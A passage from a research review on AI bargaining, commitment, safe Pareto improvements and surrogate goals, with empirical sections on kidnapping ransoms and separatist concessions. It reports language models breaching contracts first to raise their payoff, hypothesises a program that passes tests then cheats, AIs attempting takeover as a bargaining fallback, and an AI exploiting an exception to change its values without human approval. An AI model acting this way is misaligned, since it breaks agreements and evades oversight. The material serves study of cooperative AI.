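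Without a contract, the players could promise to cover each other's later moves but didn't have to follow through. Across six models, they failed to honour an average of 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. When the players could negotiate a contract that software turned into code and carried out automatically, their combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time, up from 61%.

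Contracts left in ordinary language did worse than no contract on those boards, with both players finishing only 46% of the time. A separate model decided at each turn which moves the contract covered. The terms were about as generous as in the coded contracts, but the players made fewer of the extra trades they needed, often because they thought the contract was enough.

On the unequal boards, the coded contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A losing side would welcome that result, but it gives a winning side little reason to sign. In a war, signing would at least spare the winning side further fighting, a benefit the game did not offer the stronger player.

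Both experiments differ greatly from a real surrender. The software that ran the games also enforced the contracts, and no player could become strong enough to ignore it. In a real surrender, the losing side hands over its means of resistance, and the winning side may then be strong enough to ignore whatever enforces the terms.

Models behave differently when nothing enforces the contract. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol act as customers or suppliers under 11-week contracts. Their partner was a program that kept to the contract as long as they did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it acted as a customer, typically withholding the final payment once all the goods had arrived.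 A winning side that has just collected the other side's weapons is in a similar position, because it has received what it was promised but still has to keep its own promises.

The breaches were about as common under contracts that were easy to keep, so difficult terms alone don't explain them. The instructions mattered more. Sajja and colleagues had told the models only to maximise their payoff. When they added an instruction not to break the contract first, or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 3% and 13%. So the models can keep agreements, but a losing side would need some way to know what instructions its opponent had received.

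### Can the losing side rely on the code?

The most obvious objection is that nobody can predict how a large AI system will behave by reading its code. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems will be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. But a system could hand the surrender over to a short program that controls the payment and the weapons, so the other side would have to read only that program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of another agent's program.

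An approximate reading of a program may not be good enough. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models also did worse on programs that used randomness.

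These figures are close to the minimum that the running example requires. Suppose the losing side judges the winning side's program correctly with probability a, whether the program is honest or not, and disarms if it thinks the program is honest. An honest program is worth 70a + 64(1 − a) to the winning side, and a dishonest one is worth 64a + 100(1 − a). Honesty is the better choice only if a is above 6/7, or about 86%, so it is slightly better at 88% and worse at 84%. Newer models can presumably read code better than o4-mini, but a winning side that meant to cheat would write code to mislead them. The people who wrote the test programs had no reason to do that.

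Formal proofs avoid this problem, and the winning side could supply the proof so that the losing side only has to check it. This is becoming more practical. Duclaux and colleagues had AI agents write most of their 159,000 lines of proofs in about two months, using a language that lets a computer check every step. Their programs were very small, though, and a program that controls an army's weapons would be harder to describe precisely.

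A proof about one program is also useless if the winning side runs a different one. Duclaux and colleagues show that if both sides can secretly change what their programs do, then, leaving aside randomised strategies, the only possible outcomes are those of the ordinary game without programs, which in the running example means war. Testing the program doesn't fully solve the problem, because a program that can distinguish a test from a real surrender could pass every test and then take the 100.

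Cryptography offers a partial answer. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) discusses short mathematical proofs that a particular computation produced a given result. At the time, the method could handle neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but made them run 10 to 20 times slower. A short surrender program should be much easier to handle. Most real systems instead relied on detecting and penalising cheating, which Sun and colleagues consider inadequate when a single breach can bring an enormous gain. A trusted mediator could check the program, but it might take bribes. Even a perfect proof that the right program ran doesn't establish that this program controls the weapons.

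The objection that the winning side may rewrite its program later is harder to answer. Tennenholtz's players submit their programs once and the game ends, whereas the losing side has to live with the terms for years. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also ran games in which language-model agents could rewrite their programs before each of ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's previous version. From the second round on, about 90% of the new programs reacted to the opponent's last one. Inspecting an opponent's program in such a game reveals little about what the opponent will do two rounds later.

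The losing side could ask for a stronger proof that also covers later versions of the program and any successor it builds. The winning side's program might satisfy this by rejecting every update without a proof that the new version will keep the terms, but it would then have trouble correcting its own mistakes. Binding the program also wouldn't bind its owners, who are the real players in a program game. They might still switch it off and send a different system to collect the remaining 30.

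Conitzer and Oesterheld describe another approach, in which the two sides take turns giving up options and each checks the other's last step before taking its own. Programs might do this by adding lines of code, one at a time, that rule out particular actions. There isn't always a sequence in which neither side gains by stopping early, and finding out whether one exists is computationally hard in general. In a surrender, the winner would have to give up its power to seize the loser's share before the loser gave up its last means of resistance. If the winner could do that irreversibly, the loser would no longer need to worry about how the winner's program might later change.

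## The view that agents should first make conflict less destructive

Two sides that can read each other's programs may still go to war over the terms. Some theorists think such sides should first decide what happens if neither gives way, because that is an easier question than who ought to. In the running example, they could run a simulated war with the same odds and honour the result. Like Powell's lottery, this would be worth 20 and 80 to them instead of 16 and 64, but they would use it only if bargaining failed.

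A milder war, however, also changes the bargaining before it. Suppose the two sides settle seven times in ten, with 30 going to the losing side and 70 to the winning side, and fight the other three times. On average, the losing side gets 25.8 and the winning side gets 68.2. If a simulated war replaces the real one and nothing else changes, these averages rise to 27 and 73. But a winning side that expects 80 from a simulated war has no reason to accept 70. If it holds out for 80, the losing side gets 20, which is less than its average when wars were real. The two sides therefore have to reduce the damage from conflict while bargaining as if the damage were as great as before.

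### Sending leaders instead of armies

A Pareto improvement is a change that hurts nobody and helps somebody. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves them all at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both commissions raise armies. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The parliaments don't know how likely war is, since they delegated the decision because the commissions understand it better.

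Each parliament can instead tell its commission to send only the country's leader, provided the other parliament gives the same instruction. It also tells the commission to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same game with different labels, so they should make the same choices as before. If those choices would have led to war, the two leaders now turn up and both claim the desert, which does no harm.

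Let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play a game G, and let uᵢ be player i's true payoff. A new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if it is certain that uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every player i. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof for the desert case assumes that representatives never choose an action when another would do better whatever the opponent does. It also assumes that they play two games alike if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of each player's payoffs. This second assumption is reasonable only if the commissions really mind a clash of leaders as much as a war. If they privately thought such a clash harmless, they would demand the desert more often.

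### Surrogate goals

An agent can also protect what its owner values by adopting a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats towards itself so that a threat does less harm if carried out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a business owner, Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for him. A competitor, Alice, tells the agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market.

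Suppose leaving would cost Bob $150 and gain Alice $150, while the advertisements would cost Bob $200. The agent gives in to such threats 60% of the time. Bob now makes it mind Alice burning $95 of her own money exactly as much as it minds her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can make either threat:

| | Threat to run advertisements | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (60%) | Alice +150, Bob −150 | Alice +150, Bob −150 |
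| Agent refuses and Alice follows through (40%) | Alice −100, Bob −200 | Alice −95, Bob 0 |
| Average | Alice +50, Bob −170 | Alice +52, Bob −90 |

Alice prefers to threaten to burn money, because she can make the same demand with the same chance of success, and she loses a little less if the threat fails. If the agent refuses, she burns the $95 and Bob loses nothing.

The scheme fails if the agent refuses more often because burnt money doesn't hurt Bob, since Alice would then go back to using advertisements as her threat. She must also believe that the agent cares about her burning money, and she may want compensation for the risk that it doesn't. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2026, suggests making the substitute threat even cheaper. If the agent reacted to $50 of burnt money as it does to $100 of advertisements,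 Alice could accept the scheme with more doubt about whether the agent was sincere.

Unlike a policy of refusing all threats, surrogate goals don't make the threatener worse off, so the threatener has no reason to resist them. The threatened agent also doesn't have to judge whether the demand is reasonable, as it would if it offered the threatener money to leave it alone.

The same trick works for the threat in the running example, where the losing side holds 30, the winning side 70, and an attack would leave them with 16 and 64. If the losing side's agent minded the winning side destroying slightly less than 6 of its own holdings as much as it minds an attack, a failed threat would leave them with 30 and a little over 64. The trick doesn't work for a warning, because a side that gains by attacking won't destroy its own holdings instead.

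### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program keeps an agent's original strategy and adds a step for when bargaining fails. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs negotiate over which values to give a successor. A demands a 50% share no matter what. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130%, so the device goes off.

Each AI could add a clause that applies only if the other AI's program has one too. Under the clause, both make their original demands, but if they can't agree, each proposes that they attempt to take over without any doomsday devices. If the proposals match, they do that instead. Suppose the device would cost each AI 100, and a takeover attempt is worth 30 to A and 40 to B:

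| | Neither or only one renegotiates | Both renegotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | 50 and 80 | 50 and 80 |
| What happens | B triggers the device | Both attempt a takeover |
| Payoffs | −100 and −100 | 30 and 40 |

Neither AI has lowered its demand or accepted the other's idea of fairness. They still fight and waste 30 of the 100 they were dividing. Each behaves as before against an opponent without the clause.

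A simulated war can also serve as the fallback, but as with Powell's lottery, something has to make the loser honour the result. A surrogate goal requires less of the two sides after a threat fails, because once Alice has burnt her money, neither side owes the other anything.

### A floor under failed bargaining

The takeover fallback may be too generous. Suppose A would have accepted a 20% share to avoid the device. With the fallback, refusing is worth 30 to A, so A refuses, and B gets 40 instead of 80. If B foresees this, it won't offer the fallback.

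*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes a fallback that each side can offer without this risk. The fallback gives the other side no more than that side would get by conceding everything, which here is 0. If A would have accepted 20, it has no reason to refuse and get 0 instead, so B loses nothing by offering A a fallback worth 0. Both gain if the fallback prevents the device from going off. The same is true of A's offer to B.

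The two still have to settle on the same fallback, so each program announces a set of outcomes that it would accept in place of the conflict. A's set includes every outcome that gives B exactly 0 and A anything from 0 to 100, and B's set is the same with the roles reversed. The sets overlap where both get 0. Neither AI then has any share in the successor, but the device stays off and each is 100 better off than in the conflict.

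In general, call an outcome efficient if no other outcome would help one player without hurting another. A player's floor is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome:

floorᵢ = min uᵢ(a) over all efficient outcomes a.

When the sides can split a prize in any way they like, the floor is what a player gets by giving up the whole prize. It can be higher in other games. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two AI assistants choosing among three times for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different times, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. The floor is 1 for each owner, which the third time provides.

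DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that for any program that might leave a player below its floor, there is an extended version that the player likes at least as much. If both players use extended versions, both get at least their floors. Each player only has to choose the best program given its own beliefs about the other. Those beliefs may be wrong, and the proof doesn't assume a Nash equilibrium, so the result is unusually relevant to commitment races.

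The proof does need several other assumptions:

- The players know each other's payoffs and can read each other's programs exactly.
- They choose their programs independently of each other.
- Each is certain that the other's program won't treat it worse because it offers to renegotiate or adds the floor to its set.
- A player that expects to do equally well with a larger set of fallbacks chooses the larger set.
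- If the sets overlap in several places, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Adding outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the rule's original choice must not make anyone worse off.

The assumption about being treated worse is the most doubtful. DiGiovanni defends it by supposing that A offers B a fallback only if B doesn't bargain harder against agents that renegotiate. B would then lose the fallback by bargaining harder, so it would have no reason to. But the program in the 2024 paper doesn't include this condition. It offers the fallback to any opponent with the right kind of program, including one that has become more aggressive. In the agenda, DiGiovanni acknowledges that the program needs reworking and expects this to be straightforward, but the formal details still need checking.

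The guarantee also helps only in conflicts that are worse than total surrender, such as a nuclear exchange that both sides would give up anything to avoid. In the running example, war leaves the two sides with 16 and 64, more than either would get by conceding everything, so the floor doesn't help them. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that these assumptions don't support a stronger guarantee. A player that thinks its opponent may well accept the player's own favourite outcome has reason not to offer anything more generous, and two such players can end up exactly at the floor.

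### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal of preventing other people from burning money. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each scenario has an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn its own money.

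The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model further on examples in which it responded to threats to burn money as it had responded to ordinary threats.
- **Three steps:** one prompt asked the model whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, a second asked it to rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and a third asked it to respond to the rewritten version.
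- **Three steps with fine-tuning:** they also trained the model to do the rewriting.

The three-step method runs each step in a separate conversation. When the model decides whether to give in, it sees only an ordinary threat, so it can't reason that burnt money is harmless.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate how often the model gave in. They measured the squared difference between how often it gave in to an ordinary threat before the change and how often it gave in to a threat to burn money afterwards. To look for side effects, they also used 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody made a threat. One side effect would be an agent taking its new goal too far, for example by wasting its owner's resources on a campaign against art that involves burning banknotes.

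| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, without written reasoning | Poor | More than 10 points |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Poor | Slightly more than 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Prompting also lowered some models' scores on tests of general ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it matched the ordinary responses nearly as well as fine-tuning and interfered less with the models' other behaviour.

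These results are encouraging for a first attempt, and the models were already old when the study came out. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024. That model often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The newest models presumably follow such instructions more reliably.

A more important limit is that the experiment tested only the target of the threats. No threatener had to decide whether the target really had the surrogate goal. The target's only options were also to give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer negative advertisements with positive ones. It isn't clear what the corresponding response to burnt money would be.

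### Would milder conflict encourage higher demands?

The most natural objection is that people drive less carefully when crashes hurt less. The game of Chicken shows that this can cancel out the benefit. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version in which a crash costs each driver 9. If only one driver swerves, the other gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1, and if both swerve, each gets 3. Suppose each driver goes straight just often enough to make the other indifferent between going straight and swerving:

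| | Both go straight | One goes straight | Both swerve | Chance that both go straight | Average for each driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | −9 each | 5 and 1 | 3 each | 2.8% | 2.67 |
| Milder crash only | −2 each | 5 and 1 | 3 each | 16% | 2.20 |
| Every payoff halfway to 5 | −2 each | 5 and 3 | 4 each | 2.8% | 3.83 |

If the crash becomes milder and nothing else changes, the drivers take so many more risks that both end up worse off, so the objection is correct in this case. In the last row, swerving also becomes more attractive, by just enough to leave each driver's choice unchanged.

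To produce these payoffs, Sauerberg and Oesterheld have each driver write a move on paper. The drivers have bound themselves to do whatever their agreement assigns to that pair of moves, including making payments to each other. If both write "straight", for example, they draw lots and crash only five times in twelve. The agreement also uses an extra action that gives one driver 0 and the other 8, and the driver who gets 8 then pays part of it to the other.

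Another of their schemes keeps the drivers' original payoffs but replaces the damage from a crash with a payment to an outsider, who buys the right to it in advance. In a game where every outcome except a crash is worth 6 in total, the drivers agree that if both choose to go straight, they won't crash but will pay the outsider 24. This leaves each driver with −9, the same as in a crash, so they have just as much reason to avoid it. An outsider who thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance that both will go straight should be willing to pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for this promise, and the drivers keep that money whatever happens. The outsider must have no influence on how the drivers play, and the drivers shouldn't learn the price until afterwards, because it could change what they expect of each other.

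Even if an agreement preserves everyone's demands, agents may demand more to begin with because they expect the agreement to protect them. In the example of the two AIs, suppose A will certainly accept a 50% share and B thinks A will accept 20% with probability 0.7. Without a fallback, demanding 80% is worth 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 100 = 26 to B, less than the 50 it can get for certain, so B demands 50%. If B expects a fallback worth 0, demanding 80% is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56, so B demands 80%.

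DiGiovanni proposes two conditions that A might want B to meet:

- **Participation independence:** B demands what it would have demanded if A hadn't taken part in the agreement.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** B demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that A wouldn't take part.

If B commits to demanding 80 without seeing A's program, it meets the participation condition, because A's actual choice doesn't affect the demand. But it fails the foreknowledge condition, because it would have demanded only 50 if it had known that A would stay out. If A stays out and refuses the 80, the device goes off.

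In the 2024 model, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are together enough to make each side willing to take part. DiGiovanni is less sure that foreknowledge independence is necessary, though some researchers consider it important. The example suggests that those researchers are right to worry. Joining is sensible for A because A can't lower B's demand by staying out, but A might still be better off if nobody had ever thought of fallbacks.

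Surrogate goals may not lead to excessive demands if the agent adopts its surrogate goal before the demands are set. An agent that already minds burnt money as much as real harm will set its demands as cautiously as before. If its owners set the demands after deciding to use a surrogate goal but before the agent adopts it, they have nothing to lose from a failed threat and may ask for too much.

This doesn't help with opponents that refuse to take part and then bargain harder against anyone who does. They might treat a willingness to limit damage as a sign of weakness, without examining the agent's program closely enough to see that its demands haven't changed. Threatening to withdraw the fallback won't deter these opponents, because they never wanted it.

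### Choosing an improvement, and keeping the choice open

Two agents may both want a safe Pareto improvement but insist on different ones. One might propose settling a failed negotiation by a coin toss, while the other proposes a lottery weighted by military strength. They would then be bargaining over the fallback instead of the prize, and could fail again.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, to see how often this problem arises. Letting players bind themselves to payments made improvements much more common and more valuable, especially when combined with the written moves. But it also tended to make choosing between improvements harder, because payments let one player take more of the gain at the other's expense. The floor avoids part of this problem because it gives each side something without requiring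 them to agree on a single better outcome, though they still have to bargain over anything above the floor.

Oesterheld has raised another difficulty, which the Center on Long-Term Risk summarises in its agenda. An agreement can be better than the default without being better than everything else an agent could do. Aliceland's parliament may prefer sending leaders to letting its commission play the original game, but it might do better still by ordering the commission to demand the desert at all costs. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly answer this by starting from any program a player might want to use, so there is no special default to depart from.

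The option may also disappear before anyone uses it. An AI that has irrevocably bound itself to punish every refusal can't later agree to a milder punishment. An AI could also weaken the other side's reasons for agreeing, for instance by raising its demands before it adopts a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against it acquiring bad ones. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could prevent this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach a human, but they would have to define it narrowly, because an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons might try to use it.

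DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't certain enough to rely on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering such improvements, and to persuade AI companies to keep the option of using them open where doing so takes little effort.

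## Does conceding invite further demands?

An agent that gives in to one demand may soon face another. How often this happens strongly affects whether an agent should take good terms or refuse threats as a policy. In the running example, a losing side that holds 30 gets 18 if it gives in to a binding threat and 16 if it refuses. Giving in gets it only 2 more, so it should refuse if giving in would lose it more than 2 in later disputes.

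More demands can follow a concession for several reasons. The same opponent may return because it has learned that the other side gives way, or because the concession made it stronger. New opponents may hear about the concession and make their own demands. The pattern may also reflect selection, since opponents choose whom to threaten, and a side that concedes a lot may be one that would have faced many threats anyway. In that case the concessions didn't cause the later demands, though the data can look the same as if they had.

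### The chain-store game

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) sets out the basic puzzle using a chain of shops that faces possible rivals one after another. Each rival decides whether to enter the market. If it enters, the chain either tolerates it or starts a price war that hurts both. One might expect the chain to fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

The running example becomes the same game if the losing side has ten such disputes in a row, each with a different opponent who knows what happened in the earlier ones. In the last dispute the losing side has no reputation left to protect, so it gives in and keeps 18 instead of 16. The ninth opponent knows that nothing can change the last dispute, so it makes a threat too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier dispute. The losing side gives in all ten times and ends up with 180, compared with the 300 it would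 have had if every opponent had left it alone.

Selten found this conclusion hard to believe as an account of how people behave, and thought that explaining their behaviour would need a theory of limited rationality. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a little doubt about the losing side's preferences is enough to explain it. Suppose the opponents think there is a 10% chance that the losing side is stubborn, meaning that it prefers fighting to giving in. An opponent gains 12 if its threat works and loses 6 if it leads to war, so it makes the threat only if it thinks the chance of refusal is below two thirds. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, an opponent stays away if the chance of stubbornness is above (2/3)ⁿ, where n is the number of disputes left, including its own. That threshold is 0.088 with six disputes left and 0.132 with five, so the first five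 of the ten opponents make no threat.

If one of the earliest opponents did make a threat, even an ordinary losing side would refuse. It would lose 2 by refusing, but giving in would prove that it isn't stubborn, and it would then lose 12 each time a later opponent threatened it. The sixth opponent does make a threat, and an ordinary losing side refuses about 45% of the time. If it refuses, the estimated chance that it is stubborn rises from 10% to 20%, and the seventh opponent leaves it alone one time in six. That saves it an average of 2, a sixth of 12, which is exactly what it lost by refusing. Over the ten disputes, an ordinary losing side can expect 240, compared with 180 if everyone knew it wasn't stubborn.

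A much smaller chance of stubbornness also deters opponents if there are enough disputes. With a hundred disputes and a one-in-a-thousand chance, the first 83 opponents stay away. But the losing side has to care about future disputes. An ordinary losing side gives in to the first threat if it values each dispute at less than a seventh of the one before.

Kreps and Wilson get the same result when a single opponent comes back ten times, if everyone knows the opponent's payoffs. If the opponent might be stubborn too, both sides have a reputation to protect, and each tries to outlast the other, much as in Abreu and Gul's bargaining model. They may then fight for some time, even though both expect to lose from fighting at first.

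### Ransoms and later kidnappings

The best-known estimate of how concessions affect later kidnappings comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They studied three groups of countries with a statistical model that lets the underlying rate of kidnapping change over time. Kidnappers' success in getting concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

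In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Jenkins (2018) describes three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, which say they don't pay ransoms; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries whose governments reportedly do pay. The groups' records differ less than their public positions. After 2001, kidnappers got some concession in 10.7% of cases involving Americans and 10.4% of those involving Britons, compared with 23.8% for the ten countries that reportedly pay. Eight of those ten are also in the European Union group, so the similar results for these two groups are not really independent evidence.

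Jenkins finds little sign that the American policy deters anyone. It dates from March 1973, when President Nixon told a press conference that the government would not give in to blackmail over diplomats held in Khartoum. The captors heard this and killed two Americans and a Belgian hours later. A database of terrorist attacks lists 356 Americans kidnapped from 1970 to 2016:

| Period | Americans kidnapped |
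|---|---|
| 1970–1979 | 78 |
| 1980–1989 | 66 |
| 1990–1999 (no data for 1993) | 118 |
| 2000–2009 | 48 |
| 2010–2016 | 46 |

These numbers are too small to show much. At about eight kidnappings a year, a decade would have about 80, and a policy that prevented a fifth of them would reduce that to 64. Even if kidnappings were independent, the difference between two such decades would vary by about 12 through chance alone, so a real effect of 16 would be easy to miss. The records are also incomplete. The Monkey Cage's *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive* (2018) reports that the same database has 325 kidnappings by the Colombian guerrilla group FARC, while detailed Colombian data include more than 30 times as many.

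Comparing victims by nationality doesn't support the policy. Americans are the most frequent victims in the database, followed by Britons (149), then the French (143) and the Germans (108), whose governments Jenkins presumes pay ransoms. A study of 1,185 Western hostages by the think tank New America, which Jenkins also reviews, found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens were taken, but it did find a link with what happened to them afterwards. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union but only one in four Americans. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* adds that ransom talks give governments a chance to gather information for tracing the kidnappers, which they lose if they refuse to negotiate.

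Selection effects make the American record especially hard to interpret. If 100 groups wanted to kidnap Americans, 60 for money from the government and 40 for publicity, a fully credible no-ransom policy would stop the 60. The other 40 would carry on, and anyone who looked only at their kidnappings would conclude that the policy had no effect. Jenkins lists several possible motives besides ransom, including publicity, a shield against bombing, and concessions from another government.

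Brandt and colleagues might still be right about ransoms even if nationality makes little difference. Kidnappers often take whichever foreigner they can get, and a ransom from one country could pay for the kidnapping of people from another. But if that were common, concessions in one country should increase kidnappings elsewhere. *Negotiating with terrorists* (Arin, Feess and Reich, 2011) looked for this effect in 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges across 125 countries between 1978 and 2005, and found no clear evidence of it.

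Within a country, Arin and colleagues found more terrorism when the government negotiated more. A 10% increase in the share of incidents that led to negotiations went with a rise of about 7% in their terrorism index, which combines incidents, deaths and hostages. The rise was about 4% when they counted only negotiations in which the terrorists got something. They conclude that failed negotiations are even worse than successful ones. That doesn't follow from these two figures, because the underlying coefficients are almost the same (0.98 and 1.04) and the second figure is smaller mainly because successful negotiations are rarer. Their data also contain a negotiation rate only for years in which a country had at least one incident, so a country that had deterred every hostage-taker would drop out of the comparison.

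The clearest cases of opponents making further demands after a concession are in Latin America. In September 1969 Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. The next June it released 40 for the German ambassador, and it later released 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was kidnapped that December. In Argentina the government refused to concede, but companies paid, and guerrillas raised their demands from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Yet kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused. Kidnappings declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s, which Jenkins attributes mostly to the often brutal suppression of the groups responsible. A concession seems to do more harm when the people who receive it remain free to try again.

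Ransomware criminals can demand more from the same victim more easily than kidnappers can. A kidnapper gives up his leverage when he releases the hostage, but criminals who copy a company's files before locking them can keep the copy after being paid, and the company can't check that they have deleted it. A ban on paying is also meant to discourage new attacks, but it can do so only if criminals expect victims to obey it. Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia outlawed kidnapping ransoms for a while with little apparent effect, and warns that such laws may drive negotiations underground.

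### Governments facing several separatist groups

A government with several potentially separatist minorities faces much the same problem as Selten's chain store. In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) used data on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002 and found that governments were less likely to accommodate one group if the country had many others. Governments that refused the first challenger were also less likely to face a second or third.

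The first of these findings hasn't held up well. In *SDM*, Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) listed 464 movements, of which Walter's main analysis had covered only 86. They also disagreed with many of Walter's judgements about what governments had conceded. India, for instance, gave the Nagas their own state in 1963, but Walter recorded no accommodation. Among 51 movements in both sources, Walter found no accommodation in 59%, while Sambanis and colleagues found none in 4%, or 16% on a stricter definition. When they put their own codings into Walter's model, the number of ethnic groups no longer had a significant effect. Governments may also have other reasons to fight separatists. *Why Do States Fight Some Secessionists but Not Others?* (Butt 2017) argues that governments decide mainly by how secession would affect their external security.

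This dispute is about why governments refuse, but concessions could encourage other groups even if governments never thought about their reputations. In *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, Bormann and Savun tested this directly using data on 723 ethnic groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013. They estimated how a group's chance of starting a territorial civil war changed after it saw another group win autonomy, controlling for factors such as past wars, population and income.

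When a group won autonomy after fighting for it, the yearly risk of rebellion rose by more than 2.5 percentage points among other groups that had neither autonomy nor a share in government. The effect faded almost to nothing over ten years. Groups that already had autonomy or a share in government showed no such effect, nor did groups that saw a concession made in peacetime. The peacetime estimate is imprecise, though, so the contrast between concessions made after fighting and those made in peacetime is less certain than it sounds.

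Bormann and Savun argue that other groups learn from a government's concessions which methods work. In the 1950s the Indian government made concessions to moderate language movements that rejected violence, and more groups then asked for autonomy without taking up arms. After Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists in the late 1960s, violent movements spread in the north-east. A leader of the Bodo, a people in that region, said in 1989 that the government would negotiate "only with those groups that show their force."

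This fits the distinction between threats and offers rather well. A government that meets reasonable requests early may get more requests, but it doesn't teach anyone that rebellion works. But a government can rarely tell whether a peaceful movement would have turned violent if refused, and the movement may leave that possibility open.

### Why weak states resist strong ones

States usually make compellent threats, which are meant to force another state to do something, against much weaker opponents. These threats often fail. Cebul cites a review of 15 prominent American attempts that found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes. If the weaker side compared only accepting the terms with fighting a war, it should give in more often.

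*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) attributes the failures to the damage appeasement does to a target's reputation. Suppose the losing side holds 30 and war is worth 16 to it, so it would normally concede up to 14. If giving in would also make it lose 5 in later disputes, it will concede at most 9. A winning side that understood this could demand 9 and end up with 79. If it overlooks the later disputes and demands 12, the losing side will refuse, and the winning side will get a war worth 64 to it.

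According to *Goliath's Curse*, a challenger could avoid this by asking for less or offering something in return, but military strength makes it harder for the challenger to get the information it needs. *Commitment Problems and Compellent Threats*, the Belfer Center's announcement of an earlier talk by Sechser, gives the commitment problem as a second reason for weak states to resist even moderate demands. The weak state worries that the same opponent will return with more demands, so this reason doesn't depend on its reputation with third parties.

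Success rates are a poor guide to how strength affects threats. A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that, in Sechser's data, states with less conventional military power relative to their opponents are more successful at compelling them. This is probably because weak states threaten only when they have unusual leverage over the other side, rather than because weakness itself helps. Strong states can also get many things without an explicit threat, so the data contain mainly their harder demands.

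### When opponents can read the policy

If the opponents in the ten disputes can read the losing side's program, they don't have to guess from its past behaviour whether it's stubborn. A program that gives in to binding threats will therefore attract all ten opponents, including the first, before it has conceded anything. New opponents learn nothing from a concession that they couldn't have read beforehand, so the harm comes from having the policy. The losing side could give in under narrow conditions without attracting opponents who don't meet those conditions.

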